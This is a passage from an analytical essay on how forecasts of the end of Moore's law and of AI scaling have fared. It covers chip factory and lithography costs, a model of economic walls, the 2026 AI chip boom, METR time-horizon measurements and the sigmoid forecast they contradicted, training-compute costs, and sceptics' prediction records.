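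The most direct challenge comes from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), which linked American companies to their patents over 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending had risen. According to *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an Asterisk article about an earlier version of the study, companies also produced three times as many breakthrough patents per dollar as in 1977. Asterisk's explanation is that good inventions now have more trouble reaching the market.

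That may be true of the wider economy, but it fits chips badly, because customers were buying the chips whose transistors Bloom and colleagues counted. The two findings can also both be true. If each researcher produces 50% more patents than before, but a new node needs 27 times as many patented inventions, the node still takes 18 times as many researchers.

### Factories and machines

In 1995, Moore was already worried about the cost of equipment. A typical piece had cost about $12,000 when he and his partners founded Intel in 1968, and he expected a production tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. The new machines processed about as many wafers an hour as the old ones, but each wafer had 16 times the area. Because the price had risen a thousandfold, the equipment cost about 60 times as much for the same wafer area processed per hour, before adjusting for inflation.

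A chip factory under construction in 1995 would cost more than $2 billion, and Moore expected work on the first $3 billion factory to start by 1998. Rock's law is the rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years (Conversable Economist, 2025). Moore credited it to Arthur Rock, an investor who sat on Intel's board.

Rock's law has been much less accurate than Moore's. Starting from $2 billion in 1995, it predicts that an advanced factory would cost about $360 billion in 2025. The actual cost was $10–20 billion, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *Report Shows Traditional Competition Metrics Misguided for Semiconductor Industry*. The cost therefore doubled every nine to thirteen years.

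Forecasters who assumed the old rate would continue made the opposite mistake to those who kept predicting the end of Moore's law. In *Semiconductor Wafer Fab Cost escalation a threat?* (2010), Hutcheson correctly rejected a prediction, made at an engineering conference, that factories would soon cost $100 billion. He pointed out that part of the apparent rise came from building bigger factories. Toshiba was spending $8.5 billion on one that could start 240,000 wafers a month, or about $3.5 billion for a factory of the standard size of 100,000. Bigger factories also help explain the claim in TechInsights' *Rising Wafer Fab Costs and Moore's 2nd Law* (2003) that the cost of a transistor had kept falling while factories became more expensive.

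Extreme ultraviolet lithography is probably the clearest case of getting past a limit at great expense. In 1986 Hiroo Kinoshita, of the Japanese telephone company NTT, reported printing patterns with this kind of light. In 1997 Intel and other chipmakers began funding development at American national laboratories, hoping to use the machines by the mid-2000s. But air and glass absorb the light, so the machine has to work in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. It makes the light by firing a laser at about 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. In the early 2010s the light was still far too weak for a factory to print wafers at a useful speed.

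The Dutch company ASML, which builds the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, spent more than €6 billion on the research. In 2012 its three largest customers, Intel, TSMC and Samsung, agreed to contribute €1.38 billion and to buy 23% of the company for another €3.85 billion. TSMC began mass production with the machines in 2019, 33 years after Kinoshita's report. A forecaster who said in 2000 that engineers would get the technology to work was right, but a company that had counted on having it by 2006 would have been in serious trouble.

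IET's *The price of independence* puts the price of a lithography machine at around $200 million. (The article also gives Moore's figures of $12,000 and $12 million as factory prices, but they were for a single machine.) The newest type of lithography machine costs more than $400 million, according to the International Center for Law & Economics. Its mirrors collect light from a wider angle, so it can print lines about 1.7 times finer. In 2024 Kevin Zhang, a senior manager at TSMC, said he liked the machine's capabilities but not its price, and TSMC has since planned its A14 node without it.

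### Designs and the companies that are left

Companies that buy chips from a manufacturer also face rising costs. Verdict puts the cost of a new chip at about $170 million at 10 nm, almost $300 million at 7 nm and more than $500 million at 5 nm. These appear to be design costs rather than manufacturing costs. Flamm quotes $270 million for the older 16 or 14 nm node, which doesn't fit well with Verdict's figures, so the amounts are unreliable, but the cost rises steeply within each set of estimates.

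Around 2001, more than twenty companies made chips at the most advanced node, which was then 130 nm. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel do so now. In 2014, IBM agreed to pay another manufacturer, GlobalFoundries, $1.5 billion to take over IBM's chip factories. GlobalFoundries stopped developing its 7 nm process in 2018. Rapidus, backed by the Japanese government, is trying to join the three leaders.

Most of the others stopped manufacturing at the leading edge but still sell chips. Conversable Economist explains that a contract manufacturer such as TSMC combines orders from many designers, which keeps its machines in use and spreads the cost of research. In Tom's Hardware's *Nanotech manufacturing could break semiconductor biz models*, the analyst Gasman warned that factories costing $10–20 billion could break the industry's business model. Factories did reach that price, and it became very rare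 for a company to own a leading-edge one.

The industry can't keep covering rising costs through consolidation. Going from 24 companies to three leaves each with eight times as many customers on average, enough to cover three doublings in cost. Going from three to one would cover at most another one and a half doublings.

### When buyers won't pay for the next step

An economic wall is a point where the next step is physically possible but would cost more than buyers will pay. Moore expected the industry to reach one. In 1995 he thought progress would be "controlled from financial realities", because costs were rising exponentially and revenue could not keep up for long. Chip sales were about 0.1% of world output in 1986. If they kept growing at the same rate, they would reach 1% in 2005, 10% in 2025 and 100% by the middle of the century. Moore said he would be surprised if they went much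 above 1%.

A simple model shows how the timing depends on costs and revenue. Suppose the industry can raise H times as much money as the next step costs. The cost of a step doubles every c years, and revenue, along with the money available, doubles every r years. After T years, the money available is H × 2^(T/r − T/c) times the cost. Progress stops when this falls to 1, which happens after

T = log₂(H) / (1/c − 1/r)

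years. If revenue doubles at least as fast as cost, this never happens. The table starts with an industry that could pay for the next step four times over.

| Cost of a step doubles every | Revenue doubles every | Years until progress stops | Extra years if revenue suddenly doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 12 years | 12 | 6 |
| 4 years | 8 years | 16 | 8 |
| 4 years | 5 years | 40 | 20 |
| 10 years | 12 years | 120 | 60 |
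| 10 years | 8 years | never | – |

The stopping point is very sensitive to the difference between the two rates, so a small error in either rate could lead someone to predict a wall in 12 years when there is still none after 40.

Worldwide chip sales rose from about $144 billion in 1995 to almost $800 billion in 2025, doubling roughly every twelve years. If factory costs had followed Rock's law (the first row of the table), an industry with fourfold headroom in 1995 should have stopped in 2007. The price of a factory actually doubled every nine to thirteen years, about as fast as revenue. But these prices don't show that the industry is safe, because of a selection effect. They include only the factories that somebody could afford to build. If a faster schedule would have needed a $360 billion factory, nobody would have built it, and its price would not be in the record.

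The industry also has less room to raise its spending as a share of revenue. TSMC's spending on equipment, buildings and research is often 40–60% of its revenue and passed 60% in 2021, so that share cannot double again.

When companies can't afford the next step, they usually wait longer to take it. The model of Bloom and colleagues can illustrate how slow progress might become. In the model, the growth rate of transistor counts eventually settles at the growth rate of research effort divided by β. Suppose chip companies spend a fixed share of revenue on research. Revenue grew by about 5.7% a year from 1995 to 2025, and the wages that Nintil used grew by about 3.2% a year from 1995 to 2015. After subtracting wage growth, research effort could grow by about 2.5% a year. With a β of 0.2, transistor counts would then grow by 12.5% a year, doubling roughly every five and a half years.

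That rate is slower than Moore's law but faster than recent growth in logic circuit density, which now takes about eight years to double. The estimate is rough because the value of 0.2 comes from years without a slowdown. But it suggests that an economic wall may look like a long slowdown. Rupp and Selberherr (2010) expected something similar in *The Economic Limit to Moore's Law*. They compared the coming limit on money with the limit on cleverness that Moore identified in 1975. They added that slower growth would postpone the physical limit by some years, so a forecast date for that limit might be wrong because the economic limit arrived first.

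### Money from the AI boom

In 2026 the money available grew much faster than any of the rates in the table. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), an industry body, expects chip sales of $1.803 trillion for the year, 126.6% more than in 2025, according to IT之家's *WSTS预测：2026年全球半导体市场规模达1.8万亿美元，2027年冲击2.6万亿美元* (2026). That is about 1.4% of world output, so chips have passed the level that Moore said would surprise him.

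Much of the new demand comes from AI. IANS's *Global semiconductor revenue likely to touch $1.9 trillion in 2027* (2026) reports the research firm Gartner's estimate that AI data centres account for 36.5% of chip revenue in 2026 and will account for more than 53% by 2030. Nvidia took in $115.8 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, of which $65.3 billion was profit, according to the news agency Xinhua. That profit would pay for at least three leading-edge factories. Nvidia builds no factories itself, but the higher wafer prices it pays TSMC are one way AI companies pay for the next node.

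Memory accounts for almost four-fifths of the expected increase in chip sales, so less of the money reaches the makers of advanced processors than the total suggests. WSTS expects sales of memory chips to rise by 344.8% to $1.02 trillion, and sales of logic chips by 55% to $464.5 billion. Much of the increase in memory sales comes from higher prices during a shortage. Memory makers can spend the profits on better memory, but they are unlikely to pay for TSMC's next node.

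In the first row of the table, a 55% rise in revenue postpones the end of progress by about four years, or seven if we count the rise in all chip sales. If costs double only every ten years, as in the fourth row, the same increases postpone it by about 38 and 71 years, so the effect of the boom depends mostly on how fast costs rise. These figures assume that sales stay at the new level and then grow at the old rate. If prices fall when new memory factories open, or AI companies buy fewer chips, the delay will be shorter.

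Anyone who predicts an economic wall at a particular date has to predict revenue many years ahead, and even short-range revenue forecasts have been poor. EconoTimes' *AI Memory Demand Lifts 2026 Global Semiconductor Sales Outlook to $1.8 Trillion* (2026) reports that WSTS, the industry's own statistics body, raised its forecast for 2027 from about $1.9 trillion in spring 2026 to about $2.6 trillion, an increase of more than a third.

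### Can AI make chip research cheaper?

AI also helps to design chips. In 2022 Nvidia researchers reported that an AI system had designed a circuit for adding numbers that was 25% smaller than one from a leading commercial design tool, at the same speed. Google's AlphaChip decides where to place blocks of circuitry on a chip. Google reported in 2024 that AlphaChip's layouts for three generations of its AI processors needed about 3% to 6% less wiring than layouts by human experts. But a team that included the chip-design researcher Andrew Kahng tested an earlier version of Google's method in 2023 and found that a much older technique often did better. Google replied that the team had not trained the system properly and had given it too little computing power.

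Even the largest of these gains is small compared with a doubling. If AI made every logic circuit on a chip 25% smaller, logic would be a third denser. At the recent rate of one doubling every eight years, that equals a little over three years of progress, and designers could make the gain only once. AI would change the trend that Bloom and colleagues found if it lowered the number of researchers needed for each further doubling, which these gains don't measure.

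The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI researchers can escape the trend. In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), he argues against the idea that AI systems will improve themselves until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. One of his reasons is that good ideas become harder to find, and his main example is Moore's law. He compares research to fishing in a pond where the easy fish are caught first. A better angler still faces the same pond, so returns diminish no matter who does the research. He accepts that this may not matter much for a few steps beyond current knowledge, but thinks it would add up over many rounds of self-improvement.

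Thorstad also points to the rising cost of factories and says that most forecasters think Moore's law has ended or will end this decade. Those forecasts add little to the case, because similar ones have a poor record. The argument from research productivity is much stronger and doesn't depend on them.

However, diminishing returns don't settle the matter. *Where I have landed on "ideas getting harder to find"* argues that people also get better at finding ideas, and that growth depends on the balance between the two. The equation S/A^β makes this more precise. Suppose AI does the research, and doubling the transistor count also doubles the amount of research that AI can do. S is then proportional to A, and the growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β). With the chip industry's β of 0.2, each doubling makes growth about 74% faster, despite the diminishing returns. With the economy-wide β of 3.4,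 each doubling makes it about 81% slower. Growth speeds up if β is below 1 and slows down if β is above 1, and the fact that research gets harder doesn't establish which is true of AI research.

Thorstad disputes the assumption that twice the hardware means twice the research. He cites evidence that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding. If research ability also grows that slowly, growth would slow even for a very small β. The chess and Go evidence is weaker than it looks, though, because players' ratings are on a logarithmic scale. Every 400-point gain multiplies the odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating means an exponential rise in the odds.

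His point about bottlenecks, which applies Amdahl's law to research, is harder to answer. AI can't easily speed up some of the work a new node requires, such as building the factory and running wafers through hundreds of steps, which takes months for each batch.

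## The argument applied to limits on AI scaling

Forecasts that AI will hit a wall have a much shorter history than forecasts about Moore's law, but enough have failed for people to cite them. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, cited several in a November 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman. He recalled people saying that language models would learn grammar but not meaning, then that they could write sentences but not coherent paragraphs. More recently, people had said that training data would run out and that models could not reason. Each time, he said, researchers had found a way round the problem or more scale had solved it. He admitted that he was relying only on past experience. In a January 2026 essay he wrote that every few months the public decides AI has hit a wall, while its abilities keep rising smoothly.

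Others are less careful. Dan Luu, reviewing a critic's failed predictions in 2026, joked that "maybe we'll get 50 more years" of forecasts that AI progress will end. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, Scott Alexander gave first place in his "Hall Of Fame" to a February 2026 paper, discussed below.

People who expect a wall also cite Moore's law, but as a trend that eventually slowed rather than one that outlasted predictions of its end. Marcus (2025), in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, quotes his own 2022 warning that the scaling laws were "mere observations that might not hold forever, much like Moore's Law". (Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to experiments, for how a model's errors fall as its size, data and computing power grow.) Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the same comparison in late 2024.

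### The predicted limits

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, published "Deep learning is hitting a wall" in March 2022. He argued that the measures that improved with scale, such as how well a model predicts the next word, did not capture "genuine comprehension". He gave no date and no level of performance that models would fail to reach. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Yann LeCun, then at Meta, publicly mocked him. Models have improved very much since then, but a defender can say that they still lack comprehension, and no agreed test could settle the question.

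The forecast about training text was much more specific. In 2022, researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks trends in AI, estimated that developers would run out of high-quality text before 2026. In 2024 they moved the date to between 2026 and 2032, partly because carefully filtered web pages had proved as useful as books and articles, and partly because models could learn from the same text several times. Human writing is finite, so the underlying claim still holds, but a shortage did not stop progress by the date first predicted.

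In November 2024 several news organisations reported that larger training runs were bringing smaller gains. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model improved on GPT-4 less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The investor Marc Andreessen said that models were "sort of hitting the same ceiling on capabilities". Altman replied that there was no wall. OpenAI released the model in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, at 30 times the price of its predecessor GPT-4o per word of input, and stopped selling it to developers within months. The reports seem to have been right about that model but wrong about AI as a whole, because another way of improving models was already working.

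Two more forecasts appeared in early 2026. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the measurements described below, said that an unusually fast period of growth would probably end in 2026 or 2027. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) argued that growth might already be levelling off.

| Date | Predicted limit | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| March 2022 | Deep learning "is hitting a wall" (Marcus) | Large gains since; no agreed test of "comprehension" |
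| 2022 | High-quality text runs out before 2026 (Epoch AI) | Forecasters moved the date to 2026–2032; progress continued |
| November 2024 | Larger training runs bring smaller gains (press reports) | Apparently right about GPT-4.5, but overall progress sped up |
| Early 2026 | Growth slows from tenfold a year in 2026 or 2027 (*METR Time Horizons*) | Still about tenfold a year in November 2026 |
| February 2026 | Growth passed its midpoint in June 2025 (Ge and colleagues) | Models soon far exceeded the plateau |

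### The sigmoid and METR's time horizons

Ge and colleagues used data from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR gives a model a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records which ones it completes. It also times skilled people on the same tasks. A model's 50% time horizon is the time skilled people need for tasks that the model is expected to complete half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the model works.

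To find it, METR fits a curve in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's horizon and β sets how steeply success falls off. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half at zero, so p is one half when t equals h. This is an average across tasks, and the model's chance of success on a particular task can be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon is about two and a quarter hours. On tasks of roughly that length, GPT-5 always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest.

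GPT-2 had a horizon of two seconds in 2019, and GPT-4 had one of about five minutes in 2023. METR found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, a trend that forms a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

Ge and colleagues took 15 leading models, ending with OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max of November 2025, and fitted a sigmoid instead:

h = γ × σ(δ₁d + δ₂)

Here d is the release date and γ is the ceiling. The fit put the inflection point, where growth starts to slow, at 6 June 2025. The paper doesn't give a figure for the ceiling, but a sigmoid of this kind reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. Models released shortly before and after that date had horizons of 94 and 109 minutes, so the ceiling was roughly 200 minutes.

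By the paper's measure, the sigmoid fitted the data much more closely than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340. But that measure counts errors in minutes, so the models with the longest horizons dominate it. A sigmoid with this ceiling and inflection point gives GPT-4 a horizon of well under a minute, and being wrong by a factor of five or more there adds almost nothing to the mean squared error. METR had fitted its line to the logarithms of the horizons, so a doubling from two minutes to four counts as much as one from two hours to four. Ge and colleagues acknowledged that the comparison was unfair and that they aimed to show a plateau was plausible, not to make a rigorous forecast.

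In December 2025, two months before the paper came out, METR added a result that conflicted with the curve, a horizon of 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. Ge and colleagues did not include it. The estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% range from 110 to 1,268 minutes, so it did not rule out the plateau by itself.

Later models exceeded the sigmoid's ceiling. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR published a horizon of about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and corrected it to about 12 in March. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* reports that an early version of Anthropic's next major model reached at least 16 hours in tests that March, with a range of 8.5 to 55 hours. The bottom of that range is more than twice the sigmoid's ceiling.

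METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which makes the comparison less direct. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) shows that the new tasks raised GPT-5's horizon from 138 to 214 minutes. Raising the sigmoid's ceiling by the same 55% gives a little over five hours, still less than half of Opus 4.6's score. Another source of error is that METR often had to estimate how long the longest tasks take humans. One approach in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in task length could lower the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out 60%. A 60% cut would still leave Mythos at more than six hours.

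METR's exponential trend, with its seven-month doubling time, was also too low. Starting from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 173 minutes, it would reach only about six and a half hours by July 2026. Growth had sped up, with horizons on the new tasks doubling every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024.

Ge and colleagues' claim that the data could not rule out either curve was better supported. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, reached a similar conclusion in the same month by fitting four types of curve to the newer data. The curves fitted about equally well but gave very different forecasts. Under steady exponential growth, the horizon would reach one month of human work in September 2028, and under one kind of accelerating growth in November 2027. Under the curve with a ceiling, it would almost never reach that length. The sigmoid was reasonable to consider,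 but this one had its ceiling just above the latest data, as sigmoids fitted to a growing trend usually do.

The version of the paper accepted by ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, is titled *Position* and has a firmer subtitle, "AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially". Its abstract still puts the inflection point in the past.

### Can anyone measure the curve?

The shape of the curve depends on the units, so the failure of the sigmoid does not make the exponential true. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 models' results on METR's 228 tasks in October. METR's method assumes that a task gets harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time a person needs. Nguyen and Fithian estimated that relationship from the data instead, and found that tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes were all about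 equally hard for AI.

A model that got slightly better at such tasks could therefore jump from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30. Going from 30 minutes to 5 hours is also a tenfold increase, but it takes a much larger improvement. Leading models crossed the flat stretch in roughly 2023 and 2024, so some of the speed-up measured in those years may come from the choice of tasks. The choice of tasks can't explain the continued growth afterwards or the bend that Ge and colleagues found, which came when horizons were already above 90 minutes.

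Nguyen and Fithian did not dispute that horizons had grown exponentially. When they plotted an estimate of each model's ability instead of its horizon, the rescaled points almost matched METR's. But they warned that longer tasks might include another flat stretch or an unusually steep one. The horizon could then leap or stall even if models kept improving at the same rate.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, objects more broadly that saying AI is improving exponentially or hitting a wall requires a scale on which each unit is the same amount of improvement, like degrees of temperature, and that no such scale exists for AI. The step from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would be a bigger advance than everything before it if ability were proportional to the time horizon, but about one doubling among many if ability were proportional to its logarithm. Transistor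 counts don't have this problem, although the earlier disputes about density, cost and speed show that people can still choose the wrong quantity.

On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that the capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week. The length of task that models can complete is doubling every 3.6 months, according to the same article, which is about tenfold growth a year. A working week is already about eleven times the plateau implied by the sigmoid.

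Models are weaker at work that requires judgment. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Hong tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee (*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

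### How many walls have fallen?

The five predictions in the table are not five independent tests, because they may concern only two walls. Marcus's warning, the shortage of text and the weaker gains from larger runs mostly concern pretraining, in which a model learns by predicting the next word in a huge collection of text. The two forecasts of 2026 concern how long newer methods can keep progress going, and this second wall may still arrive.

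In the earlier example, a skilled group had a 0.95 probability of passing each wall and a less skilled group had a 0.7 probability. With those values, passing two walls gives a likelihood ratio of (0.95/0.7)², or about 1.8. Someone who began with even odds would then be about 65% confident that AI researchers belong to the skilled group, or 58% if we count only the wall that researchers have clearly passed. Listing every article that announced the end of AI progress would not change either figure.

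The table's entries were also selected because people argue about them, and a forecast of a limit gets more attention when it fails spectacularly. An equally short list could show failed forecasts of rapid progress. For example, Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by around the end of 2025. The judgment tests of November 2026 suggest that this still hasn't happened.

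### What replaced larger training runs

Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning replaced pretraining as the fastest-growing sources of improvement. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, and training strengthens whatever led to successful answers. This works best when a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and programming. The model also learns to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering, so developers can often get better answers by letting it work for longer. OpenAI released the first prominent model of this kind, o1-preview, in September 2024, two months before the reports of disappointing training runs.

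Ge and colleagues built a second model around this change, in which a horizon is the product of a base ability and a boost from reasoning, each following its own sigmoid. The fitted inflection points were November 2024 for base ability and June 2026 for reasoning. The model's forecasts stayed close to METR's exponential until July 2026 and flattened afterwards.

The mathematics behind the failed forecast is still useful. Suppose ability is the product of several components, each following the standard sigmoid. Each component's proportional growth rate falls from about 1 early on to about 0 near its ceiling. The product's proportional growth rate is the sum of these rates, which is roughly the number of components that have not yet levelled off. With three components early in their growth, it is about 3, and it falls to about 2 when the first one levels off. Steady exponential growth therefore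 requires new components to appear as fast as old ones level off.

Kurzweil and Branwen describe technological progress in almost the same way, as a series of S-curves. They differ from Ge and colleagues mainly on whether to expect another curve. The paper leaves that question to people who know the field, and counting past forecasts can't answer it either.

*METR Time Horizons* gave a more specific reason to expect a slowdown. Reinforcement learning began with a small share of the computing power used for training, so companies could increase it very quickly by moving resources. Suppose it starts at 1% of the total and grows a hundredfold a year, while the total grows 4.5-fold. It would take up the entire total in about eighteen months, and could then grow only as fast as the total does. Moore's 1975 forecast of slower doubling rested on the same kind of reasoning. A growth rate that had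 not fallen by November 2026 counts against the slowdown forecast so far, but that forecast also covers 2027.

Like the move from faster clocks to more cores, the shift to reinforcement learning kept progress going by scaling something else, and it helped some kinds of work more than others. Extra cores help most with work that is easy to split up, and reinforcement learning helps most with work that is easy to check. Marcus made this point about reinforcement learning in February 2025, when he noted that companies were demonstrating it mainly on mathematics and coding. He expected it to work poorly on open-ended problems. METR's latest results partly support him, though models have become far more useful than he seemed to expect.

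The comparison between clock speeds and pretraining fails in several ways. A physical calculation showed why clock speeds could not keep rising, and nobody has an equivalent calculation for pretraining. The scaling laws describe diminishing returns, so each further improvement takes more compute, but they don't include a point at which improvement stops. Clock speeds also never returned to their old rate of growth, whereas AI developers can return to larger pretraining runs when they have more chips or better data. Reasoning also works better on top of a stronger base model.

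Single-processor performance grew much more slowly after 2004, but the time horizons METR measures for AI models grew faster after 2024. Programmers had to rewrite existing programs to use more cores, while a person could give a reasoning model the same request as before and wait longer for the answer.

### What scaling costs

The extra computing costs money. Altman said that training GPT-4, released in 2023, cost more than $100 million. Epoch AI's lower estimate of $40 million covers only the chips and energy for the final run. In 2024 Epoch found that this cost had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016. At that rate, the 2026 equivalent of GPT-4 would cost about $550 million, and the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027.

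Final training runs account for only part of an AI company's computing costs. Epoch estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which $5 billion went to research and training and $2 billion to running models for users. Most of the $5 billion paid for experiments and other work besides the final training of released models.

When models reason for longer, more of their cost comes from use rather than from training. In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, and 87.5% when it used 172 times as much computing power. As with chips, a given level of performance has quickly become cheaper even as the leading edge has become more expensive. Stanford's AI Index found that using a model as good as GPT-3.5 became about 280 times cheaper in the two years to October 2024.

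### How much chip limits matter to AI

The end of Moore's law would slow AI scaling less than many people assume, because most of the growth in training compute (the total number of calculations in a training run) has not come from better chips. It can be written as

training compute = spending on chips × computing speed per dollar × length of the run.

Epoch estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models had grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Most estimates of the yearly improvement in price-performance for AI chips are between 30% and 40%. If training runs also get 20% longer each year, the rest of the growth must come from higher spending on chips.

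| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| More spending on chips | 2.7 times | 66% |
| Better price-performance | 1.4 times | 22% |
| Longer training runs | 1.2 times | 12% |
| Training compute | 4.5 times | 100% |

The shares are calculated from logarithms because the factors multiply. The 20% is an assumption, and the other figures come from different sets of models. Epoch estimates that the cost of a run grew 2.4-fold a year, which already includes the effect of longer runs. On that estimate, cheaper computation and other efficiencies must account for a factor of about 1.9, or about 42% of the growth. Some of this came from calculating with lower-precision numbers and keeping chips busier, neither of which requires smaller transistors.

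According to the figures in the table, training compute doubles every five and a half months. If price-performance stopped improving tomorrow, training compute would double every seven months, or every nine and a half months on the other estimate. Either slowdown would be noticeable but would not look like a wall.

Spending has a more obvious limit. If the cost of training runs keeps growing 2.4-fold a year, it will rise from $1 billion to $1 trillion in eight years. Gelsinger's projection of an 18-kilowatt processor was the same kind of calculation. We can't date the spending limit exactly, because investors could lose patience much earlier, but growth at this rate is very unlikely to last another decade. Longer runs won't help much, since a company that trains for more than about a year would usually do better to wait for improved chips and methods.

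Once spending and run length stop growing, better chips will be the only source of growth in the equation. Training compute would then grow 1.4 times a year, doubling about every two years, which was the old pace of Moore's law. The chip limits described earlier would matter much more to AI than they do now.

Software could make up some of the difference, because researchers keep finding ways to get more from the same chips. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether AI systems doing this research could keep speeding up their own progress with a fixed number of chips and people. In the model, the systems must learn to do more kinds of research task and also use less computing power on each. Each new improvement takes more research than the last, as Bloom and colleagues found for chips, so both kinds of progress have to outpace that rising difficulty,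 which they did in 49% of simulations. The largest uncertainty was how quickly efficiency is improving, since existing estimates of that rate differ about tenfold.

### The sceptics' version of the error

"All exponentials become sigmoids" is true of any physical process, but it can't be used to predict when growth will level off. METR's time horizons could level off at two weeks of human work or at two centuries, and the slogan would be true either way. People who use it usually cite epidemics or aircraft speeds, where growth has already slowed. They could equally cite transistor counts in 1985, which kept growing for decades even though they also had to level off eventually.

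Some sceptics cite failed predictions. A reader commenting on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, wanted believers in rapid AI progress to compare their forecasts with the many past forecasts that failed, including predictions of disasters and of new technologies arriving by a given year. The reader also asked for a structural reason why the same blind spots could not affect AI forecasts. That request is fair, and it closely resembles the moderate form of the argument from failed obituaries, except that it is aimed at optimists. Counting failures has the same weakness here, because people remember failed predictions, such as flying cars, better than successful ones, such as smartphones.

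AI winters are another favourite example. Funding and interest collapsed in the 1970s, after early promises had failed, and again in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems (programs built from hand-written rules) shrank. Many researchers had not expected these setbacks. But two winters in the 70 years since the field got its name are a small sample. If winters begin at random at that rate, the chance of another beginning in the next ten years is about 25%. That is a reason for caution, but it doesn't show that AI will hit a wall. A winter is also a fall in funding, so one could begin while models were still improving. And people who cite the two winters seldom mention the predicted winters that never came, such as the one that the researcher Filip Piekniewski said in 2018 was "well on its way".

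Checking what a particular sceptic predicted is more informative. Dan Luu, who had earlier scored futurists such as Kurzweil, did this for Ed Zitron, a widely read critic of the AI industry, in *Ed Zitron's AI prediction track record*. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions that favoured neither right nor wrong ones, then read the posts it linked to. Luu dropped claims that were untestable or almost certain to come true. One of the almost certain claims is often quoted as a failed forecast that OpenAI would collapse, but Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

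Luu judged almost all the remaining predictions wrong. Zitron had said that Google's target of 500 million users for its Gemini assistant was so unrealistic that Google's chief executive should lose his job, but Gemini reached 750 million. He had called Meta "kind of a dying company" in November 2024, but its revenue grew 22% in 2025 and 30% in the first half of 2026. He had also repeatedly argued that models could not get much better.

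Luu's review of Zitron's forecasts uses a better method than collecting an opponent's worst quotations, though Luu chose Zitron after seeing a screenshot that mocked Zitron's record, and expected the review to contain some errors. The review is good evidence about Zitron's forecasts but weak evidence about anyone else's, so Zitron's mistake about Gemini doesn't make someone else's careful estimate of when AI spending must slow less likely to be correct.

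Luu also noticed that after several of Zitron's forecasts failed, Zitron wrote that "it isn't super useful to attach things to time" and began to make fewer dated predictions. Readers can't count an undated prediction as a failure or use it to decide when to expect a wall.
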